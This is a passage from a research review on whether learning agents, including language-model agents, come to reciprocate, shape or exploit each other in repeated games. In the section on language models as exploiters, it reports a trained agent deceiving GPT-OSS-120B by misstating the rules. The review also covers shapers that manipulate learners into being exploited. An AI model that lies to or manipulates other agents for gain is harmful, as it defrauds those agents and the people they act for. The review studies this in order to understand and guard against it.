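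Two further results are harder to interpret. In 89% of pairs, play returned to the same long-run prices from every one of the 225 price combinations. The return to high prices therefore follows any disturbance, not only a punished price cut. But forgiving strategies would also do this, and pairs with random tables returned less often and took almost three times as long. In the other test, 77% of the frozen agents undercut a grim-trigger opponent within four periods and so lost its cooperation for good. These agents had never met such an opponent and could no longer learn, so the test shows that they cannot recognise a punisher from play, but not that they would fail to learn from one.

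The agents lower their prices after a departure, which makes the simplest kind of cheating unprofitable but does not protect the high prices against an opponent that learns to cheat well. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) connects such outcomes with *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. The theoretical analysis of PPI agents allowed for the same possibility.

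### Many brief encounters

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) kept the naive gradient learner and changed only whom it meets. They gave 1,000 players random memory-one strategies for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At each step, the players paired at random, played a game of 10,000 rounds on average, and took one small gradient step against that partner. In fixed pairs, the same learners ended close to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. With changing partners, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3, with the whole population cooperating.

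McAvoy and colleagues traced how this happens in a simpler model, whose players respond only to the opponent's last move. As in fixed pairs, most players drift towards defection at first. A few begin close to tit-for-tat, and defectors hardly change them. A permanent defector never cooperates, so the gradient doesn't change such a player's probability of returning cooperation, and its probability of cooperating after a defection is already near zero. Each defector that meets one of these players, however, takes a small step towards cooperation. Once enough defectors have done so, the population becomes more cooperative and more forgiving, though not so forgiving that defection becomes advantageous again.

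The evidence for reciprocity is better here than in the pricing experiments, because each strategy consists of a few probabilities and its response to defection can be read directly, without forcing a deviation. Players in the final population return cooperation and forgive only some defections. Each player also maximised only its own payoff against its current partner.

The result depends heavily on the starting strategies. If everyone begins by always defecting, changing partners does not help, because there are no reciprocators to learn from. Wolfe and Plotkin's population ended in universal defection when all players learned at the same rate, as they do here. Meeting many partners is therefore not enough by itself, and it can do harm. In a game where two players do best by settling into different roles, players who changed partners did badly, although fixed pairs did well.

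### Reputation among 500 Q-learners

Those encounters were brief compared with the full training run, but each still gave the players thousands of rounds in which to retaliate. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) had 500 Q-learners play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. An agent cannot reciprocate with a partner it may never meet again, but it can see whether that partner has a good or bad reputation. Responding to how someone has treated others is called *indirect reciprocity*.

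A fixed social norm assigns the reputations. It looks at what an agent did and at the reputation of the partner it did it to:

| Norm | Cooperated with good partner | Defected against good partner | Cooperated with bad partner | Defected against bad partner | Result of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
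| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

The two norms that led to cooperation are the only ones under which an agent can defect against a bad partner and keep a good reputation. Under Image Score, an agent gets a bad reputation for defecting against a bad partner. Under Shunning, an agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does.

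Defecting also earns more in the round itself, so under Stern Judging and Simple Standing, an agent that defects against a bad partner gains immediately and loses nothing later. This retaliation is an act-level best response and requires no commitment, unlike Ben's retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperating with a good partner lowers an agent's immediate reward, and benefits the agent overall only if enough others treat good and bad partners differently. Chiva Gil found that once a critical mass of agents discriminated by reputation, the rest quickly followed. This critical mass was smaller under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Whether a population reached it before defectors took over also depended on the learning algorithm. Chiva Gil reports that the agents cooperated selectively, but describes no test in which defectors enter a population that has already settled. The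 norm was part of the environment, so the agents learned only how to respond to it.

### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

In all these experiments, the agents maximised their own returns. If such an agent comes to reciprocate, the outer optimiser has selected reciprocity because it increased the agent's return against the opponents in training. An experimenter can also put reciprocity into the reward. The agent may then reciprocate reliably and influence others, but this shows only that it learned the behaviour it was rewarded for, not that selection for an agent's own return favours reciprocity.

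Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, designed an agent of this kind, the Reciprocator. Suppose Ben is a Reciprocator and Ann is an ordinary learner. Ben first estimates Ann's *influence* on him, which is the return he expects given what she actually did, minus the return he would expect on average over the actions she might have taken. He estimates his own influence on her in the same way. He then keeps a running balance:

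new balance = old balance + Ann's influence on Ben − Ben's influence on Ann.

At each step he receives, on top of his ordinary reward, an extra reward of

old balance × Ben's influence on Ann.

With the payoffs from the first section, a player who cooperates instead of defecting gives the other 2 more. If both players cooperate half the time and only immediate payoffs count, cooperation therefore has an influence of +1 and defection −1. If Ann's past behaviour has left the balance at −1, defecting brings Ben an extra reward of (−1) × (−1) = 1, and cooperating brings him −1. With a balance of +1 the signs reverse, and cooperating brings him 2 more in extra reward than defecting. If the extra reward counts as much as the ordinary one, this outweighs the 1 he gives up in the game by cooperating. When Ben defects in response to a balance of −1, subtracting his own influence returns the balance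 to 0, so he does not go on punishing Ann for a single defection.

Advantage Alignment contains a similar product, which follows from the agent's own return. Zhou and colleagues instead added their product to the reward and chose its weight by hand. The Reciprocator must observe its opponent's rewards, but it needs no information about how the opponent learns.

The effect on ordinary learners is real evidence because their rewards were unchanged. In the Coin Game, a PPO learner facing a Reciprocator came to prefer coins of its own colour, and both agents earned positive rewards. Both kept collecting coins at close to the best possible rate, so the Reciprocator had not simply beaten its opponent to the coins, as M-FOS does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator reached near-full cooperation with every learning algorithm it was tested against.

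Even reciprocity in the reward did not produce a stable disposition. When Zhou and colleagues trained a Reciprocator against a naive learner on sampled games, the Reciprocator's rate of cooperation kept rising and falling. By their account, once Ann (the naive learner) cooperates predictably, her cooperation no longer differs from what Ben (the Reciprocator) expects, so her measured influence drops to zero. Ben's ordinary reward then dominates, and he starts to exploit her. This puts him in her debt, which makes cooperation rewarding again. Zhou and colleagues describe the Reciprocator's early strategy as similar to tit-for-tat, but they base this on how cooperation changed during training. A forced defection in the middle of a game would test the similarity more directly.

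### Training under random social preferences

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed the rewards in a less direct way. Before each training episode, the environment divides the agents into random groups, and each agent receives a randomly weighted average of its group's rewards. The agents see only a noisy version of these weights. The noise level is random and differs between agents, and each agent knows its own. For the final test, Baker gave every agent only its own reward and showed it the weights without noise.

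Baker's prisoner's dilemma doubles the payoffs used in the first section, so cooperating costs Ben 2 and gives Ann 4. If his reward puts weight w on his own payoff and 1 − w on hers, cooperating changes it by

−2w + 4(1 − w),

which is positive when w is below 2/3. In some episodes, then, Ben should cooperate whatever Ann does, and in others he has to think of himself. If his information is poor, he can learn something from her behaviour. She may know more than he does, and the two either belong to the same group or do not, so her cooperation suggests that he has a stake in her payoff. Following her lead is then a good policy, and an agent that follows its opponent's lead reciprocates.

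Agents that trained only on their own rewards learned to defect. Those that trained under random preferences cooperated with copies of themselves, even in the test without shared rewards. Baker then matched them with one program that always defects and another that always cooperates, and they defected more against the first. This is a proper test of how the agents behave outside their usual play, and Baker averaged the results over ten training runs. But in a related comparison, a policy counted as reciprocal if it defected just once more in ten rounds against the defector than against the cooperator, so an agent could pass while reciprocating far too weakly to make a learning opponent cooperate.

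Differences in what the agents knew were essential. When both received the same noisy information, they learned to defect. When each received separate but equally noisy information, they cooperated, but often with the permanent defector too. Baker's agents, like those of Weis and colleagues, learned to respond to an opponent's behaviour because they had no better way to find out what kind of opponent they faced.

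Baker also tested indirect reciprocity, with three agents taking turns to play in pairs while the third watched. In one test, a trained agent watched a fixed program until the last round and then played it for the first time. It usually defected against a program that had always defected and cooperated with one that had always cooperated. Agents that had trained without uncertainty showed no reciprocity in this test. The agents found it harder to remember an earlier partner while also noticing a defector, and managed it only if they had often played older versions of themselves in training.

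This method falls between the others as evidence of selection. Baker never rewarded reciprocity itself, so the agents had to discover that it was useful, but it was useful in an environment where they often shared each other's rewards. The final test removed those shared rewards without further training, so it shows that the disposition carries over to the selfish game, but not that it would survive continued learning there. Even in Baker's own training, reciprocity was much less stable when the agents never faced past versions of themselves.

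## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far began training with random or arbitrary policies, so their reciprocity must have come from training. Before a language model plays its first game, it has already learned to predict human text, including decades of writing about tit-for-tat, and its developers have usually trained it further to follow instructions. If it reciprocates after playing against other learners, it may have learned to do so during the games or before them.

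### What the models do before any training in the game

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked five models what they would do in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They asked each question 50 times, called the moves L and R, and did not name the game. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

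All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. When only the opponent had defected, four of them always defected in return, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times out of 50. The models differed more when only the model itself had defected. Claude Sonnet 4 always went back to cooperating, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so once in 50 trials.

Claude Sonnet 4 also cooperated after mutual defection, so a permanent defector would earn 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first. If each round has an even chance of being the last, defecting earns an expected total of 7.33 and cooperating earns 6. When Pal and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 that the game would end with this probability, it kept the same strategy. It seems to have applied a familiar pattern without calculating whether the pattern still deterred defection.

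The strategies also changed easily. After Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected. Reinforcement learning gives a model much the same goal by changing its weights.

### Naive training removes the cooperation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. They used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares the return from each game with the average return from similar games. Each agent maximised only its own reward. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with moves called A and B, every model's payoff started above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and gradually fell towards it.

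The same happened in two bargaining games. Split No-Comm is a text version of Duque and colleagues' bargaining game, with hats, books and balls that are each worth 1 or 10 to a player. Each player requests a quantity of every item, and if the requests exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests. In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages before making their requests. Trained models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

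Cooperation inherited from text and earlier training therefore did not protect these models from the usual result of naive learning.

### ShapeLLM

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether one language model can influence what another learns. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts the meta-game of Lu and colleagues. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an instruction-trained model with about two billion parameters, and each answers with a single token, such as C or D.

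The naive learner's prompt contains the payoffs and the outcome of the last round. The shaper's prompt adds a running count of all earlier outcomes, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count carries over across a series of five 20-round games, so it gives the shaper indirect evidence of how the opponent is changing. Both players learn with PPO, which adjusts a small set of added weights. As in the earlier meta-games, the naive learner updates after every game and the shaper only after the whole series.

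After training, each pair played 100 more games. These are the average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

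In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent earned less than mutual defection pays, as naive learners did against M-FOS and Shaper. With these payoffs, no fixed policy can earn more than 11/3, or about 3.67, against an opponent that best responds, so the shaper's 3.96 is too high to come from extortion. A score of 3.96 means that the shaper defected and the learner cooperated in almost every round.

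The shaper reached this point by first cutting its cooperation sharply, then holding it steady while the learner kept cooperating, and finally reducing it slowly to almost nothing. By then the learner would have done better to defect, but it defected so rarely that it had little chance to find this out. Another experiment supports this explanation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the actions in the opposite order, both models began by cooperating 99% of the time, and in some runs neither changed. The researchers had to add a reward for trying both moves. Inherited cooperation can evidently survive naive training if the model never tries defecting.

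Each shaper played the final games against the learner it had trained with. The scores therefore measure how much the shaper had influenced that learner, but not how well it would do against a new one.

### Other starting policies and the extra information

Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the opponent's starting policy by changing only the letters that stood for its moves. With H for cooperation and K for defection, the untrained model cooperated about 75% of the time, averaged over the five prompts it could receive. With I and X, it cooperated about 33% of the time. With N and Y, it cooperated 38% of the time after mutual cooperation and 77% after mutual defection, the reverse of what a reciprocator would do. This small model therefore had no stable form of reciprocity before training.

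The shaper exploited all three opponents, earning between 3.95 and 3.99 while they earned between 0.01 and 0.07. It took longer to exploit those that started out less cooperative, because it first had to reward them for cooperating. Presenting the payoffs as a table weakened the effect, with the shaper earning 3.50 and its opponent 0.53.

In an ablation, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won only because it saw more. They gave one of two naive learners the counts of earlier outcomes, and the pair still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, the better-informed learner earned more than its opponent, 2.60 against 1.38, but this gain came from the starting policies. When new letters changed the opponent's starting policy, the better-informed learner earned 1.00 and the opponent earned 3.00.

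However, the ablation does not isolate what makes shaping work. The better-informed learner's counts reset to zero after each game, whereas the shaper's continued throughout the series. The shaper also had a longer-term objective. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, its learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's, and it updated a fifth as often. The opponent therefore faced an agent that hardly changed, which resembles the commitment that the theorems assume. A naive agent that learned very slowly would be a useful comparison.

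### Shaping that helps both players

In the stag hunt, both players earn 4 if they hunt the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Naive pairs ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, while pairs with a shaper always learned to hunt the stag. Hunting the stag together doesn't require reciprocity, because neither player can gain by abandoning the joint hunt.

The modified prisoner's dilemma is a harder test. The shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3, which made mutual cooperation its best outcome, but the learner could still gain by defecting against an unconditional cooperator. The pair nearly always cooperated, which raised their joint earnings, measured in the original payoffs, from 2 per round to almost 6. It is unclear from these scores whether the shaper sustained cooperation by retaliating or the learner had stopped trying to defect.

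Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating then increases the shaper's reward whatever the learner does, and in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperates while the learner defects. The PPO agents with summed rewards in Duque and colleagues' bargaining game could be exploited in the same way.

### Advantage Alignment in language models

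Piche and colleagues used the Advantage Alignment method of Duque and colleagues to train agents that cooperate without being exploited. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight random seeds. The agent played a stored earlier version of itself in half the games on average. They estimated advantages by comparing games with the same random events, such as item values or hands, so that differences in return came only from the agents' actions.

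In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a permanent defector. In a sample game, the trained agent answered a defection with a defection and cooperated again once its opponent did. The bargaining results were less even. The first player's payoff comes first:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
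| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent, defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent, unconditional cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator, defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

(In Trust-and-Split, the "defectors" are GRPO agents, and the "unconditional cooperators" are GRPO agents that maximised the sum of both rewards.)

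Piche and colleagues describe their agents as partly exploiting unconditional cooperators, but their averages include two of the eight runs in each bargaining game that failed and ended in defection. If the agents in those two runs treated cooperators as ordinary defectors do, they account for more than half of the apparent exploitation in Split No-Comm and all of it in Trust-and-Split. The successful agents may therefore be closer to tit-for-tat than the averages suggest. The method is also fragile. When they applied the same settings to an Olmo model, all three runs broke down into malformed text.

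### Language models as exploiters

Piche and colleagues next trained new Qwen agents with GRPO to earn as much as possible against opponents with fixed weights. In Trust-and-Split, one such agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, after about 50 training steps. It sometimes did this by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it said that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Both opponents ran at low reasoning effort.

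The exploiters learned to cooperate with a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. A reciprocator should have this effect on agents that maximise only their own reward. The contrast with GPT-OSS-120B exaggerates the value of reciprocity, though, because the Advantage Alignment agent had trained extensively in this game and GPT-OSS-120B had not. Some of the Advantage Alignment agent's advantage may have come from knowing the rules. A fairer comparison would use a model trained equally long in the game without the shaping term.

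Skill learned against one opponent may not carry over to others. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) used GRPO to train a language model in a repeated game of hide-and-seek against a program that models another agent's learning. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model earned 1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider.

Other work uses games mainly to improve reasoning. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that self-play in strategic games raised scores on mathematics and science tests when the trained model worked in multi-agent systems. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a term for the agent's influence on its counterpart. Such training could unintentionally change how a model reciprocates, so developers would have to test for that separately.

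### Inherited or trained?

The clearest evidence that games can teach reciprocity comes from an ablation by Piche and colleagues. They removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept the same starting model, games and store of earlier versions. Without the term, every run ended in greedy play, and the average score in the prisoner's dilemma was 1.0 instead of 2.96. Agents trained with and without the term started from the same model, so the text that model was trained on cannot alone explain the difference.

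Knowledge of tit-for-tat from human text may still have helped. When told to play tit-for-tat, the model roughly managed it in the prisoner's dilemma before reinforcement learning, but did not cooperate robustly in the bargaining games. Reinforcement learning may have made a known idea easier to apply, or taught the behaviour from scratch. Duque and colleagues' small networks learned something close to tit-for-tat without any human text, so prior knowledge from such text is not necessary in the simplest game.

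Training after the text-prediction stage also shapes how a finished model behaves. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three successive versions of each of seven models: one trained only to predict text, one trained further on demonstrations, and one then trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds of several games. In a three-player donation game where players could see the previous 40 rounds, the first versions cooperated about 54% of the time, the second about 14% and the third about 10%.

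The text-only figure hardly changed with the benefit of cooperating and is close to what random choice would give, so it is weak evidence of inherited cooperation. Across six games, letting the agents see 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the text-only versions, 8 in the second versions and 11 in the third. Further training seems to have made the models respond more strongly to past rounds, which usually lowered cooperation. None of that training used these games, so a disposition measured in a finished model could come from human text or from later training on other tasks.

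In self-play, a new version changes both players and the history they produce, so Liu and colleagues also gave the second and third versions identical records from a public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a shared pool. Even when the prompt said that the current round was the last, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 and 12 percentage points on average, though results varied widely between models. Because contributing less could no longer influence anybody, some of this behaviour looks like a learned reaction to past conduct rather than a calculation about the future.

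Comparing a model before and after training shows whether its behaviour changed, and removing one part of the training helps to identify the cause. Giving the model a fixed history of interactions separates its response from its partner's behaviour. An experimenter could also measure what human text contributes by training a model on text that does not discuss reciprocity, though stories and conversations would still contain examples of it.

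### Selection among strategies written by models

Selection can also favour inherited strategies without changing any weights. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, which then ran as programs. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated this with four newer models. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. In populations of 12 agents, more successful attitudes then spread until only one remained.

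Starting from equal numbers, aggressive agents took over in 2–27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected without selection. The cooperative strategies did well partly because they retaliated. With the plainest prompt, the cooperative strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with each other in every round but with aggressive strategies in only about 3% of rounds.

This protection weakened when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random. Aggressive agents then took over in 52–77% of runs, compared with an expected 67% without selection, so cooperative strategies had lost most of their advantage. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), copying the most successful strategies tended to produce poor collective outcomes in large groups. Those experiments used games with many players, where retaliation against one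 defector also hurts everyone else.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) instead had the models choose each move during evolutionary tournaments. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Google's models were again more aggressive and OpenAI's more cooperative. These differences may come from how each company trains its models, but none of these tournaments varied that training, so their results can't establish the cause.

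### From small games to deployed systems

ShapeLLM works only on a target that keeps updating its weights on games against the shaper, so it cannot influence a deployed model with fixed weights. However, Weis and colleagues showed that agents that adapt only within a game can also be extorted. Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's rewards only during training, so the finished agent can play without them.

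The games also state every payoff and have only two players. Cooperation rates in such games may be a poor guide to how a commercial agent with different instructions would behave, since a single added sentence greatly changed the behavior of the models that Pal and colleagues tested. One-off choices are also a poor guide to repeated ones. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whereas the models tested by Pal and colleagues cooperated in most repeated games without special instructions.

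The attack on GPT-5 nano comes closest to a real threat, because the exploiter trained against a commercial model through its public interface. Training took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in fees. But the exploiter could replay the same game as many times as needed against an opponent that had no memory of earlier games. A company that kept records of its agents' dealings could notice a partner that repeatedly misstated the rules and stop trading with it.

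## Tests of trained agents: tournaments, exploiters and further training

Piche and colleagues trained exploiters against language models with fixed weights, but an exploiter can also target a learning rule by steering its updates. If LOLA can shape a naive learner, a more sophisticated opponent might be able to shape LOLA.

### LOLA against other learning rules

Foerster and colleagues first held a round-robin tournament, with each pair of algorithms training together for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA faced two kinds of Q-learner and two hill-climbing methods, one of which changes its learning rate based on whether it is winning. LOLA earned the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. None of its rivals could shape an opponent's learning, so the tournament did not test whether LOLA can be exploited.

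Foerster and colleagues used second-order LOLA, which models its opponent as a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. The table gives average returns per round, with the row agent's first. Each agent receives −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

| | Naive learner | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
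| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning against all three opponents. But against a LOLA opponent, switching from LOLA to the second-order version lowers an agent's payoff from −1.04 to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues concluded that two LOLA agents are probably in a stable equilibrium among learning rules that take local gradient steps. They tried only two alternatives and warned that an adversary using global search might still exploit LOLA.

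Lu and colleagues later found such an adversary. They trained M-FOS against LOLA with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly varied networks. M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA averaged −2.09, less than LOLA would have earned by always defecting. When they trained M-FOS with PPO, which follows gradients, it cooperated with LOLA, and the two scored −1.03 and −1.02. Gradient methods may therefore have trouble finding a way to exploit LOLA.

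M-FOS can replace its whole policy between games, so it is also not a local learning rule. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023) point out in *Meta-Value Learning* that M-FOS uses these abrupt changes to disrupt both naive learners and LOLA. The original stability claim still holds, but only for opponents that change gradually.

### Training against a best responder

LOLA and POLA anticipate only a few of an opponent's learning steps. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, tested what happens when the opponent keeps optimising. To approximate a best response, they matched POLA agents in the Coin Game with a tree search program, which simulates many continuations of the game against the actual agent before each move. The program earned more by sometimes taking the POLA agents' coins than it would have by cooperating fully, so the agents did not retaliate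 enough to make cooperation the best reply.

Best Response Shaping (BRS) trains an agent against a neural network called the detective, which stands in for a best responder. The detective learns to maximize its return against many earlier versions of the agent, with small random changes added. Before each move, it also probes the current agent by simulating each available move, followed by a few steps of random play, and recording its return. If the agent punishes theft, stealing a coin yields a low return in these simulations, and the detective learns to avoid it.

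The agent then learns to maximise its own return against the detective. The detective's moves depend on the agent's policy, so the agent's gradient includes a term for how changing that policy would change those moves. This term serves the same purpose as LOLA's shaping term but doesn't require simulating any learning steps.

An agent trained this way seeks its commitment value, so one would expect it to extort, and it did when trained with exact returns in the prisoner's dilemma. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore added training against exact copies of the agent, and the agents learned tit-for-tat. They proved that in a symmetric game, this self-play training pushes the policy in the same direction as giving both players the sum of their rewards. The agents therefore cooperate with one another partly because their training objective counts the opponent's payoff.

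In the Coin Game, the average returns per step were as follows:

| Opponent | BRS agent | POLA agent | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Permanent defector | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

Tree search cooperated fully with the BRS agents. The BRS agents lost more to a permanent defector than POLA agents did, but they retaliated more reliably against individual defections. In games between the two methods, there were 950 occasions when the BRS agent cooperated and the POLA agent defected, and the BRS agent retaliated on the next turn in 84% of them. POLA agents retaliated in 31% of the reverse cases, although there were only 72 of these.

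The POLA average combines two kinds of agent. Two of the six training runs produced agents that exploited others and could not cooperate with themselves. The other four produced more cooperative agents, which tree search exploited. Zhao and colleagues had reported that pairs of POLA agents came close to the cooperative maximum of 1/3, so their released code did not fully reproduce their result here.

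The comparison somewhat favours BRS, because BRS trains against an opponent that resembles tree search. Tree search is also only an approximate best response, so a stronger exploiter might find weaknesses that tree search missed.

### A learning rule found by training

A BRS agent has a fixed policy once training ends. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, instead trained a rule, called DUOS, for changing the policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule is a neural network that runs after every 20-round match. Its inputs include, for each of the five situations a memory-one player can face, how often the situation occurred, how often the opponent then cooperated and what the agent earned. It outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The agent never sees the opponent's payoffs,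 parameters or learning rule.

The outer optimiser selects the rule for the return it earns over a lifetime of up to 100 matches. Each lifetime starts from a random policy. In the first stage of training, copies of DUOS made up 40% of the opponents and naive learners another 40%. The rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. To improve the rule, Lee and colleagues added random noise to its outputs and reinforced the changes that led to higher returns than in other lifetimes with the same start, so they didn't have to differentiate through any agent's learning.

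In the test against a naive learner, both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS was then earning 4.39 per round, slightly above 13/3, the upper limit for any fixed policy against a best responder. Over the whole lifetime, the naive learner averaged 0.90 per round, although it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

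To test whether DUOS had learned an extortion strategy, Lee and colleagues took its policy from the fiftieth match and played it unchanged from the first match onwards. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's lifetime average fell from 3.96 to 1.42. The final policy therefore does not teach the learner to cooperate. DUOS first brings its opponent to cooperate and then takes advantage of it, as M-FOS and the ShapeLLM agent did, so it manipulates a slow learner rather than committing to a policy. The test does not measure how much DUOS gains over the best fixed policy, because a good extortion strategy would earn far more than 1.42.

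Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of all rounds and in 99.8% by the end. Copies from different training runs behaved similarly. But when DUOS trained against a copy, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of their two returns, so selection favoured rules that raised this average. This probably explains why a variant trained only against copies also learned to cooperate fully, while the learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues ended in mutual defection when they trained without naive learners.

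Lee and colleagues then trained the rule further to make it harder to exploit. In each of six rounds, they froze the rule, trained a new exploiter that could see DUOS's current policy, and resumed training with the exploiter among the opponents. They measured exploitability as how much more a newly trained exploiter earns against the rule than a simple reference strategy does. In matching pennies, where the reference is a coin toss, exploitability fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In that game, DUOS beat three of its six tournament opponents before the extra training and all six afterwards.

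The procedure had no clear benefit in the prisoner's dilemma. Exploitability relative to tit-for-tat fell from 0.106 to 0.078, well within the variation between runs. Exploitability was already low, which left less room for improvement. The procedure also gave most weight to the exploiters that made DUOS lose the most. In a zero-sum game, those exploiters also gain the most, but in the prisoner's dilemma an opponent can hurt DUOS without earning much itself.

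### Winning a tournament without winning matches

Nine methods entered the prisoner's dilemma tournament, and each pair played lifetimes of 50 matches. The LOLA and POLA entrants estimated the opponent's policy from its moves. The last column leaves out every method's games with the naive learner:

| Method | Average per round | Against the naive learner | Average against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
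| DUOS | 2.18 | 3.96 | 1.93 |
| LOLA | 1.96 | 2.90 | 1.83 |
| Shaper | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.72 |
| M-FOS | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.63 |
| POLA | 1.79 | 3.75 | 1.51 |
| M-FOS, seeing only moves | 1.73 | 3.13 | 1.53 |
| Reciprocator | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.72 |
| Naive learner | 1.64 | – | 1.64 |
| COALA-PG (reconstruction) | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.47 |

DUOS came first even though six of its eight opponents outscored it in their games together. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments in the same way, because a player can earn a high total without beating anyone. In the stag hunt, DUOS outscored every opponent but finished fifth of seven, since a player can outscore its partner only by hunting hare while the partner waits for the stag.

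Much of the difference between methods in the table comes from how well each exploits a naive learner. M-FOS earned 3.88 against that opponent and 1.63 against the rest. DUOS still leads when games against the naive learner are excluded, but by a smaller margin.

Few pairs cooperated much. Both players averaged more than 2.5 in only two pairings, LOLA with DUOS and LOLA with the naive learner. M-FOS and Shaper earned 1.42 and 1.35 with each other, which is unsurprising because both had trained only against naive learners. LOLA and POLA, which have both produced tit-for-tat in longer training, earned 1.34 and 1.39. Fifty updates may have been too few, since POLA hardly cooperated with its own copy in this tournament either.

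Four methods played all five games, and DUOS had the best normalised score among them, 0.815 against 0.713 for Shaper. In the Coin Game, DUOS finished third of five, and its learned rule was almost exactly an ordinary policy gradient. The evidence that DUOS shapes its opponents therefore comes only from games with two actions.

### Results that did not reproduce

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce published results for the methods they planned to enter, and they set nearly all the pass marks in advance. LOLA passed easily, with a self-play return of −1.04 compared with the original −1.06. Several other methods did not:

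| Method | Check in the prisoner's dilemma | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LOQA | Learned policy in self-play | 1 of 3 runs with the published settings, 0 of 3 with those in the released code |
| Advantage Alignment | Learned policy in self-play | 0 of 6 runs |
| COALA-PG | Shaping naive learners | Passed |
| COALA-PG | Training in a mixed group | Failed |
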